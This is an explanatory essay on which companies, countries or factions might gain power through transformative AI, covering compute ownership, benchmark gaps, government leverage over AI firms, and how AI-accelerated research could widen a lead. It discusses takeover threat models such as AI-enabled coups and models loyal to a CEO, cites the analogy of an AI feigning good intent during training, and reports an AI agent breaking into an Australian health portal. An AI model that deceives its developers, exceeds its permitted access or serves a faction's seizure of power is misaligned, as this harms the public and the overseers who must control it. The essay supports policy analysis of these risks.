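# Which actors might gain power through transformative AI: Karnofsky's 2022 strategy question

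## What Karnofsky asked in 2022

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. Whoever develops it first, whether a company, a government or a small group inside one of them, might gain a great deal of power over everyone else. On 24 February 2022, Holden Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* set out eleven questions about such AI whose answers he thought would help philanthropists act. One is how much it matters which country or company develops it first. Answering this includes estimating how likely each one is to do so.

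Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, and then Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that takes more risks and is now called Coefficient Giving. From June 2021 he and Alexander Berger were co-chief executives. Karnofsky (2021) explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Berger took charge of global health and wellbeing, while he kept the grants on AI and pandemic risk and the "worldview investigations", the in-house research behind those grants. Karnofsky and Berger (2022) reported in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that the organisation recommended over $400 million of grants in 2021, but that $300 million of this went to GiveWell's recommendations.

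Karnofsky also had a personal tie to one of the contenders, which is relevant to any comparison he might draw between AI companies. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is president of Anthropic. When he left Open Philanthropy, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024) that being married to the president of a major AI company was a particular reason to make his role in Open Philanthropy's funding decisions less ambiguous.

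Karnofsky published the list because more money was available than people knew how to use well. About five months earlier, in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), he had written that even $1 trillion sent to "the right place" would not let anyone stop worrying about AI, since nobody knew which actions would help. In the 2022 post, he called high-quality research the bottleneck. Until that research improved, he expected to find few well-targeted ways to use money, political influence or connections at AI companies.

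### Transformative AI, alignment and takeoff

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had introduced the term "transformative AI" six years before the list. Since a comparison with the industrial revolution leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits any one of these descriptions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that then drives the transition.
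- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Transformative AI is a looser standard than artificial general intelligence, which can do any intellectual task a human can, or superintelligence, which far exceeds humans in almost everything. AI could be transformative while being good at only a few things. This matters for a question about power because a government could use tools such as AI surveillance and weapons to control people long before any machine matched humans in every area.

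By 2021 Karnofsky was mostly concerned with AI that automates science. In *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021) he described a feedback loop in which AI systems produce ideas, the ideas produce resources, and the resources go into building more AI systems. Standard growth models imply that such a loop would make productivity explode. *How to make the best of the most important century?* points out that the government of the country where this happened first could then make many of the crucial decisions about the new technologies, and that the leading organisations could have unusual influence over those decisions. In the same essay he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

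Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, rather than aims of its own. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra 2021), a guest post on Karnofsky's blog, compares the developer to an eight-year-old who has inherited a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave in a trial, and a candidate who is pretending to mean well may behave exactly like a sincere one until hired. Deep learning developers have a similar problem, because training rewards a system for performing well but gives little insight into how it does so.

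The comparison between actors depends on alignment being solvable, because if alignment fails badly, the winner of the race will not control anything. Karnofsky observed that people who expect alignment to be easy tend to care most about who develops advanced AI first, since they assume the developer will be able to use it. A reader commenting on the 2022 post pointed out that AI could be perfectly aligned with people whose values are bad, and proposed adding a question about how good the future would be if alignment succeeded.

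Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being roughly as important as it is today to transforming the world. Karnofsky asked whether takeoff would be slow enough for the challenges to become common knowledge in time, or fast enough to take the world by surprise.

### How much it matters who is first

Of Karnofsky's eleven questions, the closest to "which actors will gain power?" is "How should we value various possible medium-run outcomes relative to each other?" His examples of medium-run outcomes are transformative AI arriving first in country A or country B, first at company A or company B, and five years sooner or later than it otherwise would. In Appendix 1 of the post, *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, he called the contest between two countries a simplification. He wrote that development might also be gradual and multipolar,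 with several actors staying close and none dominating, and that a company might matter because it was the most prominent in the field when transformative AI arrived, whether or not it was first.

A medium-run outcome has value here only through what it leads to. Karnofsky's long-run outcomes run from utopia to dystopia, with a world under misaligned AI as another possibility and various middling futures besides, such as a world government whose leaders care little about general flourishing. He wrote down no formula, but the reasoning is that of expected value. Let v(o) be the value of a long-run outcome o, and P(o | A) its probability if country A is first. Then

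value of A being first = Σ P(o | A) × v(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. The case for preferring A to B is the difference between A's sum and B's. To judge a policy that favours A, one also has to know how far it shifts the odds that A will be first.

Answers to the subquestions in Appendix 1 would provide inputs to this calculation, and some bear on P(o | A). Karnofsky asked what can be learned from history, policy and culture about the general competence of different governments and societies, and about how likely each is to understand and reduce catastrophic risks. He also asked how likely a dominant country would be to host an effective "long reflection", a sustained period in which people would decide together what they want from the future before doing anything irreversible.

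He then asked how likely each country is to develop transformative AI first by default, and how plausible policies might change those odds. His examples were immigration, subsidies for chip factories, and export controls. The answer depends on how many years remain before transformative AI is developed. A chip factory takes years to build, so a subsidy could do nothing for a country's position in three years but matter a good deal in fifteen.

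On coordination, Karnofsky asked what the prospects were for deliberate, enforceable agreements between governments or between companies, and how likely one company or country was to use another's insights about alignment. If such insights spread easily, it matters less which developer is careful. The list of subquestions ends with a bracketed note, "luke add more?", presumably meant for his colleague Luke Muehlhauser.

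Forecasting who will lead is therefore only one input to judging who should. The subquestions also cover companies less than countries. The main comparison includes companies, but the items on competence and default odds concern only countries, and companies come up again only in the item on coordination.

Open Philanthropy had struggled with this kind of judgment for some time. It often could not tell whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, a problem that its post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) calls "sign uncertainty." Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risks or give an advantage to states with lower safety standards. The post also shows how a risk of harm lowers a grant's expected benefit. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit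 is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units and each unit costs twice as much, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt.

### How takeoff changes the answer

Karnofsky thought the value of a medium-run outcome depended heavily on takeoff, and he sketched three versions of it in Appendix 1.

| Takeoff | Pace | Who could matter most |
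|---|---|---|
| Extremely fast | A self-improving AI goes from not very capable to able to take over the world within weeks or less, with no clear warning | Even a small organisation with a small head start |
| Fast | About 5–10 years from a world much like today's to economic growth of at least 100% a year, or a change just as dramatic | A few companies, or a single country |
| Slow and multipolar | Clear, widely accepted signs well over a decade before any point of no return | No one actor: all major countries stay relatively close |

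Growth of 100% a year means that the economy doubles annually. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

A six-month lead matters much more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. An extremely fast takeoff would be over in less than six months, so the second-placed developer might have no chance to catch up. In a ten-year takeoff, six months is a twentieth of the time, and rivals could catch up unless the lead helps the leader pull further ahead. Karnofsky stipulated which actors would matter in the fast and slow versions, and did not claim that this followed from the pace. He added that some of the properties could be mixed and matched. One country might be far ahead in a slow takeoff, or several might stay level in a fast one. Predicting the number of contenders therefore requires evidence about the gaps between them and whether those gaps grow, as well as a forecast of speed.

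Karnofsky thought that if takeoff is fast and only a few actors matter, it makes sense to work on alignment in advance and to care a lot about the culture and practices of the particular companies and governments that might lead. Improving institutions in general seemed better to him if takeoff is slow and multipolar. He found a very slow takeoff hard to reconcile with transformative AI arriving within a few decades.

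An actor also gains little from a head start it cannot keep. Karnofsky asked separately what an AI company or government should do as it nears transformative AI. He reported that in a broad range of the hypothetical scenarios he had worked through, keeping thieves from stealing a trained AI's code seemed both extremely difficult and extremely important.

Karnofsky also noted that the contest might take place inside a country. He suggested, as a possible early application of AI, that police forces and armies might come to rely heavily on AI-controlled robots. That would open up "different dynamics of potential coups", as people competed for control of their own country's forces. This could happen before highly general AI existed. Comparing country A with country B could miss the eventual winner, which may be a faction that nobody would have listed as a contender. Karnofsky gave the idea one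 sentence, with no mechanism or probability, and he knew of no ongoing work on early applications of this kind. Tom Davidson, his colleague at the time, later wrote about AI-enabled coups at length.

### The integrated model

Open Philanthropy had made one attempt to answer the medium-run question as a whole. Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, both researchers there, led work on what Karnofsky called an "integrated model", a single rough spreadsheet covering the main factors together. One set of entries gave the default odds that each country would gain a decisive lead, meaning an advantage in AI large enough to overpower everyone else or dictate terms to them. Another set gave estimates of how interventions would change those odds. A third gave the odds of different outcomes if a particular country had the lead. Combining the three gives an estimate of how much good or harm an intervention would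 do.

Karnofsky considered the result hard to follow and "probably brittle", because small modelling choices might make a big difference. He thought people would be right to mock it if Open Philanthropy relied on it for high-stakes decisions.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the reasoning is brittle. Suppose a policy raises country A's chance of a decisive lead by five percentage points, all at B's expense, and a good long-run outcome is ten points more likely under A than under B. The policy then adds 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or half a percentage point, to the chance of a good outcome. If A's advantage is really two points, the gain shrinks to a tenth of a point. If B would handle things slightly better, the policy does harm. Nobody can measure whether the advantage is ten points or two, because the event has never happened. Side effects can also outweigh such a small gain, and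 Karnofsky believed that most efforts to favour an actor also risk speeding up the race.

The team therefore used the spreadsheet mainly to try many combinations of assumptions. They looked for conclusions that held across most combinations, and for assumptions that mattered a lot and that further research could pin down. This seems sensible, since the model's totals shouldn't be trusted.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the spreadsheet model or any conclusions from it. The research Karnofsky and Berger list for 2021 includes the list of questions and a draft report by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, but no integrated model. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, mentions Davidson's modelling of takeoff speeds, a related subject, but not the spreadsheet. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* (Open Philanthropy, 2024) also omits it, though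 it covers about a decade and includes several reports by each of the two men. Davidson has since moved to the research organisation Forethought (Forethought, *Tom Davidson*). Without the spreadsheet, outsiders cannot know which countries it covered, what odds it gave them or whether any conclusion proved stable.

Karnofsky thought a good answer would be very valuable. If funders were ready to bet that some medium-run outcome was clearly good for the long run, they could put money and talent into building up AI in a particular country, slowing it down, or helping companies with particular properties. He guessed that for many such outcomes one could productively spend billions of dollars, several times what Open Philanthropy recommended for all causes in 2021. But the bet had to be "at least a somewhat robustly good" one. In a footnote, he explained that such a bet could have downsides but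 had to look good on the best reasoning and discussion that people could reasonably manage. He would not want to start spending on that scale before good arguments against the bet had been properly considered.

Karnofsky estimated that fewer than 20 people across all organisations worked full-time on questions like the eleven on his list, though he found it harder to count those working alone. He knew of little direct work, apart from the spreadsheet, on what conditions to hope for when transformative AI arrives.

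## Measurements of which companies and countries lead, and who can command them

Karnofsky wanted the default odds that each country or company would develop transformative AI first. Nobody can measure these odds directly, but researchers can measure how many specialised chips each actor owns and how well its AI models score on tests, both of which affect the odds. American companies led on both in 2026, by a wide margin in chips and by some months in models.

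### Who owns the compute

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone owned roughly a quarter of the world total, with the computing power of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and most of that was in chips of its own design. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

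Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI found that the five companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025, while the Chinese share fell.

These figures are less precise than they look, because owners don't publish full counts of their chips. To estimate who bought Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the hyperscalers, and checks the result against each company's equipment spending. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so Chinese developers can use more compute than they own.

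This may partly explain why estimates of the national gap differ. Epoch's shares imply that the five hyperscalers alone own about 13 or 14 times as much as all Chinese companies. Parrack's 2026 Forethought analysis, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November 2026, puts it at roughly seven to one.

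National totals can also be a poor guide to how much compute a single developer has. OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI. Parrack estimates that one leading American developer has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, far less than the national ratio. If the Chinese government pooled its companies' compute and the American government could not do the same, the national ratio would overstate the American lead. But Google, the largest single owner, had nearly five times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined at the end of 2025, so China would have trailed Google even with complete pooling.

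Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to examine the site's cooling equipment, since the heat a building can shed limits the power its chips can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the three buildings already running held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the earlier 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, which gives the site about 81,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

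The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. This ratio doesn't measure America's compute relative to China's. Horinger had used only about 11% of the 910C chips sold, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites match or slightly exceed it. One country might also concentrate its chips in a few giant sites while another spreads them over many smaller ones.

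Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, they come to roughly 690,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.1 million at Colossus 2, a single American site. China also has 910Bs and Nvidia chips, which this figure leaves out.

### Who has the best models

Compute is an input, so researchers compare the models themselves using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from the same results, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be ranked together. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's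 GPT-5, from August 2025.

The scores below come from Epoch AI and show the field at the end of 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

| Model | Developer | Country | Release | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | US/UK | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–159.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | US | December 2025 | 152.0 | 148.8–157.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | US | November 2025 | 149.9 | 146.7–152.5 |
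| Grok 4 | xAI | US | July 2025 | 147.4 | 145.1–149.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | China | September 2025 | 145.3 | 139.8–153.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | China | November 2025 | 145.1 | 142.8–147.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | China | December 2025 | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 |

The intervals for the top three overlap, so the index could not show which American company was ahead. But every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

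Capability does not rise in proportion to compute. Epoch's estimates suggest that xAI used over 100 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, yet Grok 4 scored only about two points higher. Epoch notes that the Grok figure is speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference in compute. A country with a small share of the world's chips can evidently stay fairly close to the leader in capability for a time.

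Percentage gaps between American and Chinese models are a poor guide to how long it would take to catch up. In April 2026 Caixin Global (2026) reported a finding from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that the two countries' top models were only 2.7% apart. Six months later *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. On Epoch's scale, Qwen3-Max was about 6% below Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4 was only 18% below Gemini 3 Pro, although it came out more than two and a half years earlier, in March 2023. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so a percentage difference has no fixed meaning.

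A lag in months is easier to interpret, but harder to measure than it seems. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Researchers understate the lag if they compare the Chinese model with the American model that scores just above it, and overstate the lag if they use the one just below. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' releases and measure the distance between the curves.

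The newest estimates differ somewhat. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months as of November 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch compared types of release rather than countries, but the best open-weight models in its data at the end of 2025 were Chinese. If that stayed true, China's average lag on Epoch's index was at most about four months.

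Even then, China may not have been catching up in capability. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, about the same as the gap of nearly 9 between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max in 2025. But the frontier was rising faster, so the same gap in points amounted to fewer months. Between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the frontier rose by less than one point a month, and at that pace 8 points would take about nine months.

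An average over many tests can also hide a large gap in a skill that matters for power, so a country whose models are slightly behind at most things could be well behind at hacking. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of the tests gives a model a software vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

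### What could narrow or widen the gap

The American lead in chips depends partly on export controls, which limit the chips and chipmaking equipment that companies may sell to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia because it makes fewer and weaker chips. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because the controls restrict its best ways of expanding.

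One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds AI chips data fast enough to keep them running. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But it also projects that Nvidia will get about nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte in 2028, up from nearly three times in 2026. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produced for it in 2028, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but only around 11% of the compute.

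There are already signs of a chip shortage in China. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make. China has the advantage in electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a huge expansion of power generation that could help China narrow the gap with the US. For now, though, the Horinger study suggests that chips are the tighter limit, because Huawei has access to abundant energy there and still has far less compute than the leading American site.

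The quickest way for China to get advanced chips may be a change in American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep export controls, estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The think tank also argues that Huawei could increase production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not make half as much as Nvidia. That implies a much larger gap than Epoch's factor of 25, so the size of Huawei's disadvantage is uncertain, although both sources consider it large.

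Smuggling adds to China's supply of chips, but probably not enough to change the balance, since closing the gap with the hyperscalers would take millions. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024. Even if these were all H100s, 100,000 would equal only about 2% of Google's compute at the end of 2025. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest $3 billion of chips also reached China through Malaysia.

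Chinese companies can also benefit from American chips without importing any. Many of them publish their models' weights, so cloud companies elsewhere can run those models on hardware they already own. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services therefore helps Chinese models spread. This could narrow the gap in users and influence, though it does not give Chinese developers more compute for training.

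Theft could close the gap in models much faster. Parrack argues that the American lead is illusory if China can steal a model's weights, copy its training secrets, or distil it by training a new model on its answers. He adds that American developers are not on track to protect themselves against a state. This supports Karnofsky's concern about stolen code and means a lead on the index may not last even if nobody slows down. A lead in compute is more secure because thieves cannot copy a data centre.

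### Forecasts of who will be first

In about 2019, before the current field took shape, one forecaster informally guessed that there was a 40% chance that a company which did not yet exist would be first to develop transformative AI, a 40% chance that an existing company would be, and a 20% chance that it would be another actor, such as a university or national laboratory. The forecaster counted startups that a larger company later bought as new companies. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, the forecaster thought a new company's chance of being first was lower, perhaps 20%, because existing companies would have had less time to decline.

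Part of this forecast has held up well. Google and OpenAI both existed in 2019 and are still at the frontier, but Anthropic, founded in 2021, joined them within a few years. The forecaster also expected big technology companies to act as investors and to benefit from their infrastructure, and Anthropic does rely on Google and Amazon for compute. A new developer today would have to rent compute from companies that build competing models. Its position could become even harder, because the top developers' compute has grown faster than the world total, and Epoch expects they may take a much larger share within a few years.

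This is weak evidence about who will develop transformative AI first, because it was one person's judgment and the present leaders have not yet developed it. Still, three of the four American developers in the table above have scores too close to tell apart, which is a reason not to assign most of the probability to any single company.

### Whether governments can direct the companies

A company that owns compute may not have the final say over it. If the American government can direct its AI companies, their lead is also the government's lead. Otherwise, a company might become more powerful than the state it operates in. Several episodes in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of whether the government can direct these companies, and in most of them it asked for little.

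Export controls are the strongest example of a government prevailing over a company. After the United States tightened its rules on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had been selling to China, Nvidia paused official exports there and gave up sales in a large market. Huawei then overtook it as the main source of AI compute in China. The government later shifted toward what Nvidia wanted, and by April 2026 the company was preparing to export the more advanced H200.

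The government has a harder time controlling where chips go after a sale. Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore, rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Investigators have examined whether its chips reached China, and Megaspeed denies that they did. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's top lawyer called the official in charge of export controls in 2025 to ask about the investigation. The call shows that Nvidia had access to the official, but not that it changed the outcome.

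The government has been much less forceful about the models themselves. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal officials examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release, but developers can decline. Newsday reported that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

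On 29 September 2026, about 20 executives and investors had lunch at the White House and signed a commitment they called "morally binding". Among them were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that the commitment encourages companies to set up internal controls during training, name a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to a committee, which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be.

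Görgen considers this a victory for the companies, and the text of the agreement seems to support that view. They accepted recommendations that nobody can enforce, and the president signed the document too. But the government does not seem to have demanded more. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and said that the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues. The government may still be able to give orders that it chose not to give here, so the episode is better evidence of what this administration wanted than of the limits of its power.

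The companies have been preparing to write more of the rules themselves. Since July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have met to discuss a joint standards body, which they plan to launch by early 2027. One of its tasks would be to decide how companies report incidents. Görgen reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the developers would have to create it without the government. But not all the companies want to keep governments out. The day before the White House lunch, Amodei gave the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks.

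Governments outside the United States had less influence over these companies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. It later apologised.

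## Models and estimates of how a lead could become lasting power

The leading American AI companies are only a few months apart, and a lead that small would not normally give any of them much power over the others. That might change if AI took over much of the work of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger gap in capability, because the leader would make more progress each month. She thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead when AI matches people at AI research will soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

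### How a lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability

A simple formula gives a sense of the sizes involved:

gap in capability = normal yearly progress × speed-up × lead in years

Here the speed-up is how many times faster than normal the leader improves its models. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. With a three-month lead and a speed-up of 1, meaning the normal pace, the gap is 14 × 1 × 0.25 = 3.5 points.

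| Speed-up | Gap with a three-month lead | Time to cover it at the normal pace | Gap if rivals copy every advance after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 3.5 points | 3 months | 1.2 points |
| 2 | 7 points | 6 months | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 35 points | 2.5 years | 11.7 points |

For comparison, GPT-5 scores 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 14 months earlier.

The gap widens because the leader speeds up before the follower does. Suppose AI starts to accelerate a company's research once its models reach a certain level, and the follower reaches that level three months after the leader. For those three months, only the leader moves at the faster pace. After that, both do, and the gap stops growing. The follower is still three months behind, but each company now makes much more progress in three months.

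This assumes that the speed-up stays constant. Suppose instead that the leader works at twice the normal pace for three months and then at four times the normal pace. After six months it has gained 21 points. The follower, going through the same stages three months later, has gained 7, so the gap has grown from 7 points to 14. The gap then stays at 14 because the follower also moves to four times the normal pace. It grows again only if the leader speeds up further. But if research hits a bottleneck and the leader drops back to the normal pace, the gap returns to 3.5 points within three months.

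The formula also assumes that rivals never copy or steal the leader's advances. A rival that could copy each advance after a month would be only about 12 points behind, even with a tenfold speed-up (last column of the table). Stealing the leader's best model would close the gap at once, though the thief would need enough chips to run it and would fall behind again without further thefts.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the follower gets no speed-up until it reaches the level where the leader's speed-up began. A follower can use its own weaker AI or buy access to the leader's. If it works at twice the normal pace while catching up, it reaches that level in six weeks instead of three months, and a tenfold speed-up for the leader produces a gap of 17.5 points instead of 35.

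One of Cotra's two proposed remedies would make this kind of catching up easier by requiring AI companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. Rivals could then use the leader's best AI in their own research. This would prevent the leader from keeping the speed-up to itself, though a company with more chips would still have an advantage because it could run more copies.

Cotra's other remedy would limit what a company could do with its lead. Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and adopt internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train the models differently. She notes a third party would have to check compliance with both rules.

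A gap in index points is not itself power, and there is no known way to translate it into military strength. Cotra's argument for how such a gap could lead to power starts with defence. Developers already need AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them, and she expects auditors, police forces and armies to come to rely on AI in the same way. If one company's AI were far ahead, only that company's AI could protect people against it. The police and the army would then depend on a single supplier, whose systems might be loyal to its chief executive. The company could also keep its best AI off the market and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

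### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this inside Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. With that range, the formula above gives a gap of 4.6 to 10.5 points for a three-month lead.

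The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

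METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". People were still doing much of the work that AI would do in Cotra's argument.

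Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic thus seems to believe that leaks would help rivals speed up, which is some evidence that secrecy helps preserve a lead.

Google DeepMind's experience looked different at first. It reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed the Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

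In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Recursive self-improvement here means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug the next AI. His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI could have become more useful within weeks, or it could be contributing a lot to progress that is still no faster than before. The October report is better evidence about pace because it gives measurements.

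Together these reports provide decent evidence that AI has sped up research at one company, and weaker evidence about the others. They don't show that leads are growing. A lead would grow only if the leader sped up well before its rivals, and Cotra observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for a couple of years.

It is also unclear how large the speed-up could become. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simplified version of this loop, improving AI by one point helps research enough to add another *r* points, which in turn add *r*² points, and so on. The gains die out if *r* is less than 1, for a total of 1/(1 − *r*) points, and continue indefinitely if *r* is 1 or more. On Naam's estimate, *r* would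 be between 0.1 and 0.2, so each point of progress from other causes, such as more chips, would become only 1.11 to 1.25 points.

METR's assessment, published after Naam wrote in September, points to a stronger feedback loop. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI then multiplies progress by about 1.67 (2 ÷ 1.2), which corresponds to an *r* of 0.4. That is at least twice Naam's figure but still far from 1. The comparison is crude, and Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

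In Cotra's mechanism, any speed-up that reaches the leader first widens the gap, even without a self-sustaining feedback loop. But her more alarming conclusions seem to require a large speed-up. At twice the normal pace, a company three months ahead has an advantage worth six months of ordinary progress, and it is hard to see how that alone would let it defeat an army. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes a possible outcome in which bottlenecks severely limit progress, competitors soon catch up and governments adapt without much difficulty.

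### How a small group could turn AI into control of a state

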